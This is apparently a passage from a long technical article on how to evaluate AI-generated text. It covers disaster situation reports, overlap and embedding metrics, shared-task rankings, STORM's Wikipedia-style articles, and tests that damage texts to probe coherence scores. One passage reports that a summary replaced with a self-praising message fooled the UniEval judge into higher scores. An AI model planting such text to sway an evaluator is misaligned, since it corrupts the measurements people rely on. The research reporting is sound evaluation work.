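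The generated reports seem to have covered about as many of the 15 topics as professional reports do, but we can't safely conclude that they covered more. The professionals' averages on Idai, Irma and Maria ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 depending on the event and judge, so a system that scores 0.80 is close to normal practice, even though it is a fifth short of full coverage.

These results depend on verdicts by models, so Kumar marked 100 slots from Idai reports without seeing those verdicts. Gemini agreed with Kumar on 91% of the slots (kappa = 0.80). Luna agreed on 83% (kappa = 0.62), but its kappa was 0.47 for generated reports alone. Kumar was the only annotator and had also approved the list of slots, so independent aid workers might agree with Gemini less often. Nobody checked the models' verdicts on the other four disasters.

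With every judge and every disaster, the generated reports stated their own date, number, issuing organisation and authority less often than professional reports did, scoring 0.20 to 0.46 lower on the 0-to-1 scale. Tweets do not include this information, and a model cannot supply an agency's authority. Other gaps were less consistent. Under Luna, the generated reports scored 0.29 lower on displacement for Idai and 0.07 lower for Maria, but 0.04 higher for Irma, so a study of Idai alone would have made displacement look like a consistent weakness.

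### Most official figures were not in the tweets

Kumar used a program, not a model judge, to compare the figures. It extracted the numbers from each generated report, from professional reports issued the same day, and from all of that day's tweets in the collection. It converted "1.7 million" and "1,700,000" to the same value, left out dates, and counted two figures as matching only if they were exactly equal. The table gives average percentages for the three disasters with enough professional reports.

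| Share of figures | Idai | Irma | Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures found in the generated report | 11.0 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| Official casualty figures found in the generated report | 33.0 | 52.1 | 12.5 |
| Generated figures found in the official report | 14.9 | 16.3 | 15.3 |
| Official figures found in the day's tweets | 14.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Generated figures found in the day's tweets | 85.4 | 90.1 | 85.8 |

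A report could therefore fill nearly every slot while omitting about nine in ten official figures. Reports omitted casualty figures less often for Idai and Irma, perhaps because people tweet death tolls more often than figures such as the number of latrines needed. However, the 52.1% for Irma comes from only eight pairs of reports.

The last two rows suggest why so few official figures appeared. The systems mostly repeated numbers from the tweets, and the tweets contained few of the official ones. A better model could not have recovered figures missing from the tweets it was given. Those tweets came from HumAID, a labelled set of about 77,000 drawn from some 24 million, and some of the missing figures may have been in the rest. Kumar suggests connecting such systems to the channels that official figures come from, and using social media to flag places and needs that someone should verify.

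A generated figure that is absent from the official report is unverified but not necessarily false. It might be an early local count that the agency had not yet confirmed, or it might be a rumour, and the program cannot distinguish between the two.

Exact matching is also a rough tool. Kumar checked 100 of the program's decisions by hand:

| Program's decision | Checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure is absent from the tweets | 50 | 45 |
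| Official figure appears in the tweets | 25 | 4 |
| Generated figure appears in the tweets | 25 | 24 |

The middle row looks alarming. A day's tweets contain many numbers, and a count of 40 damaged schools in a sitrep will match a distance of 40 in a tweet. Generated figures seldom match by coincidence because the systems took them from the tweets.

The program's two kinds of error on official figures partly cancel out. On Idai it matched 14.3% of them. If only 4 in 25 of those matches are real, they make up about 2% of all official figures. But the program also missed real matches for about one in ten of the other 85.7%, which adds roughly 9%. The corrected share is then about 11%, below the program's 14.3%. Because the samples are small, 5% or 20% would also be plausible, but in either case the systems would still miss most official figures.

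The hand check did not cover matches between generated and official reports, so the 5.4% to 11.0% in the table's first row is less certain. Coincidental matches could inflate it, and rounding could lower it, since "about 3,000" does not match 3,012. Puebla and Kerala had higher shares, 21.0% and 21.9%, and more of their official figures also appeared in the tweets (36% and 39%). This fits the idea that the source limits how many official figures a generated report can include, but each of the two disasters has only eight pairs of reports.

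Any score based on a professional reference compares the generated report with information that the system never had. A low score could mean that the system overlooked something in the tweets or that the tweets did not contain it.

### BERTScore fell as completeness rose

Kumar next scored the generated reports on Idai, Irma and Maria against professional reports from the same day or the nearest available date, and tested whether more complete reports scored higher.

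ROUGE-L had almost no relation to completeness. Its Spearman correlation with completeness was 0.07 on Idai, changed sign between disasters, and was not statistically significant on any of the three. BERTScore had a clear relation in the wrong direction, tending to be lower when a report filled more slots. Its correlations were between −0.43 and −0.47 on all three disasters and remained significant after a correction for running nine tests.

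The third method was a general model judge, Gemini, which rated each report from 1 to 10 for usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility without seeing the slots. Its ratings correlated positively with completeness on Idai (0.25) and negatively on Irma and Maria, but none of these correlations was significant after the correction. The change of sign is probably not due to the use of different completeness scorers, Gemini for Idai and Luna for the hurricanes, because the Idai correlation stayed positive (0.17) when a model from another family scored completeness. A developer who tested the judge only on Idai might have adopted it and then been misled on the next disaster.

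Luna's part in the hurricane results also matters for BERTScore, because Luna agreed poorly with Kumar on generated reports. Random errors in completeness scores are unlikely to explain BERTScore's negative correlation with completeness, since they would only weaken a correlation. A tendency to give long reports too much credit could contribute to it.

Length is in any case part of the explanation. On Idai, longer reports were more complete (a correlation of 0.53) and had lower BERTScores (−0.45). These two facts alone would make completeness and BERTScore move in opposite directions, even if BERTScore had no other connection with content. A partial correlation estimates what remains among reports of equal length. Writing B for BERTScore, C for completeness and L for length:

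partial correlation = (r_BC − r_BL × r_CL) ÷ √((1 − r_BL²) × (1 − r_CL²))

With Kumar's values, this is (−0.426 + 0.446 × 0.532) ÷ 0.758, or about −0.25. Length alone would predict a correlation of −0.24, so it accounts for more than half of the original −0.43. The remaining −0.25 is modest, but it gives no reason to think that BERTScore rewards coverage once length is controlled for.

Extra words normally lower BERTScore's precision, but that may not fully explain why longer reports score lower here. Kumar used a RoBERTa model, which takes at most somewhat under 400 words of input. Unless Kumar split the reports first, the scores compare only their openings, so nothing on the later pages could have lowered them. Longer reports would then score lower because they open differently, which might partly explain the −0.25.

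The reversal also appears when scores are averaged for each system. BERTScore ranked the four systems in exactly the opposite order to completeness on Idai and Irma, and in nearly the opposite order on Maria (correlation −0.8). With only four systems, an exact reversal would occur by chance once in 24 tries, but the result matters because competitions publish system rankings.

These correlations concern only completeness. They do not show whether reports with more official figures scored higher or lower, which an aid agency might care about more.

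### The same length effect in German summaries

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found a similar length effect on a quite different task in *MÖVE*, a benchmark from the Berlin company Bundesdruckerei that tests 39 language models for use in German public administration. Its summarisation test uses official documents such as EU laws, Swiss court decisions and ministry publications, each with a reference summary. The score is the average of four parts: BERTScore, a similarity score for whole texts called SemScore, the share of summaries written in German, and "factual correctness". For the last, GPT-4o Mini splits the candidate and the reference into claims and checks how far each set supports the other. This part therefore measures agreement with the reference summary, which is not quite the same as truth. Dalerci and colleagues also calculate ROUGE and BLEU, but leave them out of the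 overall score because they measure shared wording more than meaning.

BERTScore tended to be lower for summaries that were longer relative to their references (a correlation of −0.37), while factual correctness was unrelated to length. Mistral Large 3 ranked first on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked second and 29th. Dalerci and colleagues found that the judge reduced wordy summaries to about as many claims as short ones, which removed the padding before scoring. For the ministry publications and court decisions, whose reference summaries average under 100 words, the input limit is much less of a concern, and surplus words are a convincing explanation for the lower BERTScores.

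The two scores conflicted for only 6 of the 39 models, and those six wrote summaries that averaged more than three times the length of the references. The other 33 ranked similarly on both scores, so BERTScore can be a reasonable guide when systems write summaries of about the right length.

Whether BERTScore should penalise length depends on the task. MÖVE's prompts mostly asked for something brief, in one case five to eight bullet points, so a summary three times too long does not follow the instructions. In Kumar's study, the extra length came with more of the topics that professionals cover. BERTScore does not distinguish between these two kinds of addition, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the task calls for brevity or broader coverage.

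### Three competitions in 2026

Competitions, including one for situation reports, still rely heavily on similarity scores. Teams in LT4CPR's *Shared Task on Situation Report Generation* (2026) built systems that turn crisis-related social media messages into structured reports. LT4CPR, a workshop on language technology for crises, hoped to speed up work that it says people commonly do by hand within 24 hours of a disaster and then repeat daily.

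According to Kumar, the official results rank systems by the mean of BERTScore F1 and BLEURT, the metric trained to predict human ratings. The guidelines also provided for comparing reports bullet by bullet, which became a secondary result, and for checking whether systems gave each statement the right confidence label, which the official scoring program did not do. The ranking therefore may not favour the most complete reports, though Kumar tested neither BLEURT nor the competition's own references. Those references cite tweets, so systems may be able to reproduce their content more easily than the figures in an OCHA sitrep.

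Averaging two metrics can also give them unequal influence. In *CrisiLangs* (2026), which tested systems that write crisis warnings in five languages, every unrescaled BERTScore fell between 0.865 and 0.925. If LT4CPR's BERTScores were as close together and its BLEURT scores were more spread out, BLEURT would largely decide the ranking. *CrisiLangs* also reports that the default ROUGE software discards Greek and Cyrillic letters, so only about 2% of the words in the Bulgarian references and 5% in the Greek ones remained for comparison, mostly digits and names in Latin script.

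LongEval, at the CLEF evaluation conference, asks systems to answer scientific questions from ten supplied documents per question. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, describe its headline metrics as ROUGE and BERTScore, computed against hidden reference answers. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG*, count 33 measures in the organisers' report, including the share of cited documents that are relevant and the share of expected pieces of information ("nuggets") that an answer contains.

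Michaels and Johnson entered four systems, and the one with the highest similarity scores did not come first on any of the other measures in the table below. The last column shows the share of an answer's claims that its cited documents support, according to a single model judge that nobody had checked against human judgments.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Nuggets covered | Claims supported |
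|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.308 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.443 | 0.528 |
| Gemma, basic search | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.210 | 0.741 |
| Gemma, with citation checks | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.758 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest similarity scores and the fewest supported claims. Michaels and Johnson conclude that it picked out relevant documents and then answered largely from memory. The Gemma system with citation checks declined to answer when it found no evidence, which lowered its similarity scores. But it also covered the fewest nuggets, so its low scores were partly deserved. It did better than the basic Gemma system on supported claims, but the difference was not statistically significant.

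Claude covered more nuggets than GPT-5.5 but had a lower BERTScore. Its BERTScore recall was slightly higher (0.217 vs. 0.210), so its lower overall score came entirely from lower precision (0.097 vs. 0.242). Longer answers produce this pattern, as in MÖVE, but Michaels and Johnson do not report the answers' lengths.

Yang and Wu's results incidentally show how much ROUGE-L can vary without a meaningful difference between systems. Two of their nine systems had effectively the same settings but scored 0.147 and 0.155. That difference is 40% of the range across all nine, which scored between 0.147 and 0.167. In nuggets covered, the same two systems differed by only 0.004, while the nine ranged from 0.282 to 0.367.

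In Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *MultiClinSum-2 Shared Task*, part of the biomedical contest BioASQ, systems summarise clinical case reports in 15 languages. The leaderboard orders entries by BERTScore and also shows ROUGE and a model judge's ratings. The center warns that a system can come first on BERTScore but lower on faithfulness to the source. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis et al., 2026) reports that this happened in English, where the team ixa-sum led NLP4Health on BERTScore, 0.88 to 0.87, but trailed on faithfulness, 0.73 to 0.76, and on completeness, 0.83 to 0.94.

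In 7 of the 11 languages with at least two ranked teams, the leader on BERTScore also had the higher completeness rating. In English, though, the system that ranked first by 0.01 on BERTScore left out noticeably more of the key clinical information, according to the judge model. The judge, EuroLLM-9B, was fairly small and gave every listed entry between 0.68 and 0.71 for fluency, so it may not separate good summaries from mediocre ones very well either.

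## STORM's encyclopedia articles: overlap as a secondary check on detail

Some contests rank systems by BERTScore, but a developer can also use a similarity score as one measurement among several. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) evaluated STORM, a system that researches a topic on the web and writes a Wikipedia-style article with citations. They measured overlap with the real Wikipedia article, had a model grade the text, checked the citations, and asked experienced Wikipedia editors to read a sample.

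STORM looks at Wikipedia articles on related topics to find perspectives for the new article to cover. For each perspective, it simulates a conversation in which a writer asks questions and an expert answers them from search results. It turns the conversations into an outline and writes the article section by section. The test used 100 recent, heavily edited Wikipedia articles, averaging about 2,160 words. Editors had created or heavily revised them after the language models' training cutoff, so the models were less likely to have memorised them, though the training data may have included earlier versions of some. The researchers also removed the real articles from the search results.

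### Counting names

Besides ROUGE, Shao and colleagues used entity recall, which measures detail by counting proper names. A program lists the people, places, organisations and other named entities in both articles:

entity recall = entities found in both articles ÷ entities in the reference

Suppose the reference contains this sentence:

"Minister Ana Duarte blamed engineer Paul Stein for the flood in Riverton"

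The reference sentence "Minister Ana Duarte blamed engineer Paul Stein for the flood in Riverton" has three entities. A candidate that says "Engineer Paul Stein blamed minister Ana Duarte for the flood in Riverton" contains all three, so its entity recall is 3/3, although it reverses who blamed whom. ROUGE-1 also misses the reversal. "A minister held an engineer responsible when the town flooded" is true but names none of the entities, so it scores 0/3. That score is reasonable as a measure of detail, because the sentence is vague, but not as a measure of accuracy.

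STORM made errors of this kind. One article said the Crimean Bridge was completed in June 2020. According to the cited source, passenger trains first crossed it in December 2019, and it opened to freight trains in June 2020. A sample article on the drummer Taylor Hawkins describes his sister Heather as younger than him in one paragraph and older two paragraphs later. An overlap metric that counts names would count hers whether or not the article gets her age right.

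### Which scores agreed

Shao and colleagues compared STORM with three simpler systems. One used no search, one searched once for the topic, and the third, called oRAG, also searched for each section heading in its outline. The model judge, a 13-billion-parameter grading model called Prometheus, scored each article from 1 to 5. The other scores are out of 100.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Entity recall | Organisation | Coverage |
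|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 25.6 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 4.60 | 4.16 |
| One search | 28.5 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 4.22 | 4.08 |
| oRAG | 44.3 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 4.79 | 4.70 |
| STORM | 45.8 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| STORM without an outline | 26.8 | 12.8 | 7.4 | 4.87 | 4.37 |

STORM scored higher than the three simpler systems on all five measures. Its leads over oRAG were statistically significant on entity recall and coverage, but not on ROUGE or organisation.

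The two systems that write section by section score much higher on ROUGE-1 than the rest. Length probably explains much of the gap, because a model that writes a whole article in one go tends to stop early. A 700-word article can't score above 49 on ROUGE-1 F1 against a 2,160-word reference, even if every word matches.

Even STORM included only about one in seven of the names in the Wikipedia article. This figure is hard to judge because nobody measured how many names two human-written articles on the same topic would share.

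Removing the outline nearly halved entity recall, while the organisation grade rose slightly. (Shao and colleagues write that every metric got worse, but their own table shows this increase.) The higher grade may have been right, since a short article can be well organised. The judge's coverage grade did reflect the missing content, falling from 4.88 to 4.37. Testing whether organisation grades measure coherence at all would require deliberately damaged texts.

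Prometheus also couldn't process a long article in full. The researchers trimmed each one to 2,000 words by repeatedly cutting text from its shortest section, so Prometheus scored coverage on the trimmed versions.

### What the editors noticed

Ten Wikipedia editors, each with at least 500 edits, rated articles by STORM and oRAG on 20 of the topics, with two editors per topic. They used a 1-to-7 scale, so only differences within each pair of columns are comparable.

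| Criterion | Judge: oRAG | Judge: STORM | Editors: oRAG | Editors: STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.90 | 3.99 | 3.63 | 4.03 |
| Organisation | 4.79 | 4.82 | 3.25 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.45 | 3.93 | 4.15 |
| Coverage | 4.70 | 4.88 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Verifiability | – | – | 3.85 | 3.80 |

The judge and the editors both rated STORM higher on the first four criteria. The judge's scores differed significantly on every criterion except organisation, which was the only one on which the editors' scores did. The judge gave both systems nearly full marks for organisation, which left little room to separate them. The trimming may also have hidden clutter, since it shortened the smallest sections first and editors complained about articles with too many headings.

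The editors' ratings are also an unreliable standard. The editors agreed little on organisation (alpha = 0.22). They preferred STORM's article in 26 of 40 comparisons, but coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The citation check used a small language model to judge whether the cited passages supported each sentence. STORM scored 84.8% on citation recall and 85.2% on precision. One of the researchers then read the unsupported sentences in ten articles and found that the most common fault was an unjustified link between pieces of information. For instance, an article on Lahaina said that religion had always been paramount in the town's life, but the source it cited was about Hawaii and never mentions Lahaina.

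The editors made the same complaint about irrelevant or loosely connected material 11 times, including once about a long digression on the band KISS in an article about an Australian football final. A citation check can catch an invented connection, but it won't flag a digression if the source supports each sentence.

The editors' most frequent complaint, made 12 times, was about tone, which none of the automatic measures covered. One editor counted 17 uses of "significant" in the Lahaina article. Another objected to a promotional sentence about a film but conceded that the source did say it, so in this case following the source closely made the tone worse. Editors also objected to words such as "now" that don't give a date, and in six comments they said that important information was missing from articles the judge had graded close to 5 for coverage.

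All ten editors still agreed that STORM could help them prepare to write an article. Digressions and promotional phrases do less harm in preparatory material than in a published article.

### STORM as a baseline in 2026

Later researchers have used STORM as a baseline. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) describe Wyvern, a system that writes illustrated technical reports and then revises or deletes claims that its sources don't support. They asked 27 researchers and engineers to choose a topic they knew and compare Wyvern's report with one by STORM, WebThinker or WikiAutoGen. These topics had no human-written reports to serve as references, so ROUGE was not an option.

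All seven people who appear to have completed the comparison with STORM preferred Wyvern's report for structure, coverage, factuality and usefulness. Yet Prometheus, using Shao and colleagues' trimming procedure, gave STORM a perfect 5.00 for coverage and Wyvern 4.19. Motetti and colleagues point out that trimming removed most of the text from longer reports. A newer judge, DeepSeek-V3, also scored STORM slightly higher on coverage, 4.44 to 4.37, while Qwen3-32B scored Wyvern higher, 4.93 to 4.44. These averages cover 27 reports by Wyvern and only nine by STORM, so differences in topic may account for the smaller gaps.

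Judges that compared two reports directly came closer to the human preferences for STORM and WikiAutoGen, but not for WebThinker. Report order also affected the verdicts in 36% of DeepSeek-V3's comparisons and 31% of Qwen3-32B's. A smaller judge, Prometheus 2-7B, always chose the first report.

Citation scores also varied between studies. Motetti and colleagues measured a citation recall of about 52% for STORM, far below the 85% in the original paper. The two percentages are not comparable, because Motetti and colleagues ran STORM with a different language model and different topics, and they checked single claims, while Shao and colleagues had checked whole sentences. The comparison within the Wyvern study is more useful. Wyvern reached 74%, up from 61% before its revision step. Motetti and colleagues checked 60 of the claim verdicts by hand and agreed with 93% of them.

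They also came across a clearly false statement in a Wyvern report. The statement matched its source, which was wrong. Neither the revision step nor the citation score could have caught this, because both check only whether a statement is supported by its source.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Reporter*, do have references for their 247 tasks, but they don't count shared words. GPT-4.1 drafted the references from existing professional reports, and experts edited them. A model judge then grades the candidate and the reference separately, from 0 to 10, on criteria such as coherence and coverage of a checklist:

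score = 100 × tasks where the candidate's grade is at least the reference's ÷ all tasks

Grading the candidate and reference separately removes the effect of order, and a report isn't penalised for wording its points differently. But the score doesn't show how far a candidate falls short. If the reference gets 8.5, candidates with 8.4 and 3.0 both fail. GPT-4.1 also helped to draft the reference it graded, which may have raised the score candidates had to reach if it favours its own style.

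A STORM-style system adapted to include images scored 15.6 overall. Deep-Reporter scored 27.2 with the same language model and 37.9 after further training. The adapted STORM matched or beat the reference on coherence in about one task in ten.

### The case for keeping overlap scores

These problems with judges are a reasonable argument for keeping overlap scores as a secondary check. Overlap scores take little compute and need no language model. The same two texts always get the same score, whichever order they come in, and a confident tone doesn't in itself raise it.

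The argument works best when a developer compares a system with an earlier version on the same topics, because many distortions, such as the reference writer's choice of words, then affect both versions roughly equally. If a change to the search component drops half the relevant names, entity recall should fall.

STORM's own tests offer some support. When Shao and colleagues removed the simulated conversations and had the model write all its questions at once, the average number of sources fell from 100 to 40. The share of named entities from Wikipedia's headings that appeared in STORM's outline fell from 45.9% to 39.3%. Soft recall, which uses embeddings to compare the headings, fell from 92.7 to 88.8.

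Removing only the perspectives from STORM still cut the number of sources to 54 and lowered entity recall for the headings to 42.7%, but soft recall barely moved, at 92.4. Soft recall may not be sensitive enough to detect this kind of loss. A model that did no research scored 87.7 on it, presumably because headings such as "Early life" and "Career" suit almost any biography. For detecting lost detail through overlap, counting names looks better than measuring general similarity.

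Cost is now a weaker argument for overlap scores. Ye and colleagues graded all 247 reports for about $15, or 6 cents each. Checking the evidence and editing the references took about 180 hours at $20 an hour, or $3,600. Overlap scores also need references, so they would have saved only the $15. They make more financial sense where references already exist, as on Wikipedia or in an agency's archive.

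### A test on peer reviews

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of overlap scores in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to write peer reviews of computer science papers, and a second version to write authors' replies to reviews (rebuttals). They call overlap scores "secondary diagnostic indicators" and do not use them to select models, for the usual reasons that synonyms get no credit and a review can use the reference's vocabulary to argue the opposite.

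They were also surprised that the untrained Qwen model matched or beat GPT-5.2 on overlap, and took this as a sign that the scores reward superficial wording. Their human evaluation only partly supports that interpretation. The table shows each system's ROUGE-1 score and how often annotators preferred its text to the human-written text.

| System | ROUGE-1, reviews | Preferred, reviews | ROUGE-1, rebuttals | Preferred, rebuttals |
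|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.228 | 25% | 0.338 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.234 | 45% | 0.352 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 90% | 0.391 | 55% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.341 | 80% | 0.420 | 70% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.354 | 85% | 0.428 | 80% |

ROUGE-1 agreed with the annotators more closely than Su and colleagues acknowledge. On rebuttals, it ranked the five systems exactly as the annotators did, including the untrained Qwen above GPT-5.2. On reviews, it misplaced only GPT-5.2, which gives a rank correlation of 0.7.

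This is still weak evidence for ROUGE. The preference rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 comparisons per system, so the gap between 80% and 90% may be two votes. Length could also explain both the ROUGE-1 scores and the preference rates. Claude and Gemini scored much lower on a format check that penalises texts outside a range of 2,000 to 10,000 characters. If their reviews were far too long or too short, their length would have reduced ROUGE-1 and perhaps annoyed the annotators.

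The two Qwen rows are the most important comparison here because they show the same system before and after training. Training made the annotators slightly happier with the reviews and greatly improved the reference lists. Su and colleagues penalise any review that cites a paper the system had not retrieved, and the average score on this check rose from −0.82 to 0.86. Training rewarded the check directly, so a gain is unsurprising. The check is also narrow, because it fails a real paper cited from memory and passes a retrieved paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Still, it is a large improvement for the system to stop inventing references.

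After training, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.013, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.140 to 0.135, and from 0.177 to 0.161 for rebuttals. The new version was the better reviewer, so rejecting it because of its lower ROUGE-L would have been a mistake.

A model judge was not obviously more dependable than an overlap score. When Su and colleagues asked one to choose between the trained and untrained reviewers, the win rate was 60%, 50% and 35% in three runs on the same inputs. With the order swapped, it was 35%, 25% and 45%. An overlap score would have been the same in every run, though it could still have been wrong.

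For a team that writes flood reports, the most defensible use of entity recall is probably to compare versions of its system on the same past floods, with report length held roughly constant. If recall falls from 40% to 30%, software can list the names that disappeared. Missing hospitals and districts would suggest a fault in the search, while missing officials might only mean that the new version quotes fewer speeches. Someone has to read the list to tell which, and the reports still need fact-checking even if the score holds steady.

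## Damaged texts: what coherence scores detect

STORM's organisation grades did not show whether a model judge's score measures coherence at all. A direct test is to damage a decent text in a known way and see whether the score falls. The test needs a control, which is an edit of similar size that keeps the meaning. If the score falls as much for the control as for the damage, the metric is responding to any change.

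A text can be incoherent in several ways, and testing whether a score detects each one requires a different kind of damage. Swapping neighbouring words in a flood report ruins local fluency, which is how naturally each sentence reads. Shuffling the sentences disrupts the order of ideas but leaves each sentence fluent. Adding a sentence about a football final breaks topical unity. Changing the death toll only in the annex creates a contradiction without affecting fluency, order or topic.

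### Swapped words in financial summaries

Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, damaged only the local fluency of summaries. T5-small, an older language model, had produced the summaries from London-listed companies' annual reports, which average about 80 pages. About once every ten words, the researchers deleted a word, swapped two neighbouring words, or hid a word and had the language model BERT fill the gap. The table shows how often the original summary scored strictly higher than its damaged copy.

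| Metric | Word deleted | Words swapped | Word replaced by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 82.6% | 0% | 98.2% |
| ROUGE-2 | 95.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| ROUGE-3 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 92.2% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| BERTScore | 60.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| BARTScore | 63.6% | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| BLEURT | 55.6% | 63.2% | 57.4% |

ROUGE-1 gets 0% on swapped words because it ignores word order, so the original and damaged texts always receive the same score. Deleting a word sometimes raises ROUGE-1, since removing a word that isn't in the reference improves precision.

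The other ROUGE scores look better here than they would on most reports. The references were sections of the annual reports, such as the letter to shareholders, and the summariser copied most of its text from the same reports. The two texts therefore share long runs of words, and almost any edit breaks one of those runs. Zmandar and colleagues conclude that ROUGE suits copied summaries and that model-based metrics suit reworded ones, but they damaged only copied summaries.

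The experiment also has no control in which words are changed without damaging the summary. BERT's replacements unintentionally come close to one, because a likely word may be a harmless synonym, but it may also change the meaning, for example from "profit" to "loss". ROUGE-2 fell for 99% of these summaries, so it can hardly have distinguished harmless replacements from harmful ones. It would probably fall just as reliably if a careful editor improved every tenth word.

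BERTScore and BARTScore did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. BERTScore's input limit can't explain this, because the damage was spread evenly through the text, including the first page.

### How MAUVE compares two collections

Some metrics compare a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, so that no generated text needs a matching reference. The best known is MAUVE, from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*. Its software works as follows:

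1. It takes a large sample of each kind of text. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 generated texts per system.
2. The language model GPT-2 turns each text into one vector, read at the text's last token.
3. The software sorts all the vectors into clusters, 500 by default, and calculates the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. These shares are P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones.
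4. It measures how far P and Q are from a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1.

The measure in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical:

KL(Q|R) = the sum, over all clusters j, of Q(j) × ln(Q(j) ÷ R(j))

KL(Q|R) is high when the system writes things that people don't, such as endless repetition, and KL(P|R) is high when it fails to write things that people do. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve, with coordinates e^(−5 × KL(Q|R)) and e^(−5 × KL(P|R)). MAUVE is the area under that curve, and it equals 1 when the system's shares are identical to those of people.

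Suppose there are just two clusters, and the human texts split 50–50 between them while the generated texts split 90–10. At λ = 1/2, the mixture is 70–30, the two divergences are 0.116 and 0.087, and the point on the curve is (0.56, 0.65).

Pillutla and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare texts from eight versions of GPT-2. MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the workers' ranking on how human the texts seemed, and 0.86 on how much sense they made. But MAUVE doesn't measure coherence directly. It can detect incoherent texts only if their vectors fall into different clusters from those of coherent texts, which depends on the model that produces the vectors.

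### Blind spots in model-based metrics

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested MAUVE on Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens by replacing ten consecutive tokens in each with random ones. Compared with a set of undamaged paragraphs, the originals scored 0.961. The score fell to 0.949 with the random tokens at the start, 0.898 with them in the middle, and 0.005 with them at the end. GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby words, so the vector MAUVE takes from it at the last token mainly describes the end of the text. A set of reports with garbled openings and sound final paragraphs could therefore score well.

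Using the model RoBERTa for the vectors fixed this problem, and MAUVE then fell to 0.10 or lower wherever the nonsense appeared. The RoBERTa version still failed the test in which He and colleagues shuffled the sentences, but a version using ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words, passed it.

When He et al. cut off the ends of news summaries, BERTScore's F1 did not fall as it should have. Summaries of the same article tend to be most alike at the beginning, so cutting the end raised precision enough to offset the loss of recall. They recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight.

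UniEval, a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, scored fake summaries higher on average than real ones. When each news summary was replaced with a message that began "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary", UniEval's average coherence score rose from 0.897 to 0.903, and its overall score from 0.864 to 0.905. ROUGE-L fell by more than half, which is a reason to use a crude overlap score alongside a model's score.

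He et al. found that most metrics passed most of their tests, and presented the failures as a reason to combine metrics. BLEU passed every translation test, although newer metrics match human ratings of translations more closely. A metric can therefore pass damage tests and still rank ordinary texts poorly.

"Coherence" in a results table can also mean only how predictable a text's tokens are to a language model. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) uses the word this way and acknowledges that the measure gives limited coverage of how the parts of a text fit together. Predictability is a poor substitute for coherence because nonsense can be highly predictable. In tests by He and colleagues, perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was as low as 4.5 for random strings of common four-word phrases, compared with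 25.6 for real Wikipedia paragraphs.

Garcés Arias also tracked how predictability changed over the course of 250 generated texts and compared this with human texts. How closely a text matched the human pattern correlated only 0.15 with its quality ratings. The same comparison for repeated phrases gave a correlation of 0.54. The two raters judged overall quality, not coherence, and agreed only moderately, so we can't tell from these figures exactly what the predictability score missed.

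### CHORD: nine kinds of damage and a control

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, designed a metric called CHORD to respond to coherence in particular. Like MAUVE, it compares two collections of texts, but it gets its vectors differently:

1. The software puts each passage into a prompt that ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:".
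2. The open model Qwen3.5-27B processes the prompt but writes nothing. The software reads the model's hidden state at the last token, a list of 5,120 numbers from the third-to-last layer. At that point the model is about to sum up the passage in one word, so the numbers should carry information about its coherence.
3. For every two passages, with lists a and b, the software calculates a similarity that is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart:

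   k(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖² ÷ 2σ²)

   Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the lists, and σ is the median distance between human passages. Two typical human passages therefore have a similarity of about 0.61.
4. It combines the average similarities into the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²):

   MMD² = average within the generated texts + average within the human texts − 2 × average between the two

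If the three averages are 0.64, 0.62 and 0.60, MMD² is 0.64 + 0.62 − 1.20 = 0.06. When both collections are of the same kind, the averages are nearly equal and MMD² is close to 0.

For the damage test, Liu and colleagues took 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. A language model rewrote one, two or three sentences in each to introduce a contradiction, a reversed cause, a broken transition or a change of topic. Simple programs shuffled sentences or words, repeated sentences, or mixed in sentences from other documents or from a weak text generator. As a control, up to three sentences were paraphrased without changing their claims.

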